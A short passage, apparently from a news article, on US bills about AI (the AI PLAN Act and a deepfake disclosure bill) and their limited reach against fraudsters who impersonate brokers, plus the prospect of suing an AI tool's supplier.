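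A few US proposals concern AI. The AI PLAN Act would require a report, and another bill would require disclosures on deepfakes and other AI-generated audio and visual content. Criminals who already impersonate licensed brokers are unlikely to comply with the disclosure rule. Proof of AI use could also support a lawsuit against the company that supplied the tool, but the couple would first have to identify that company, if there was one.
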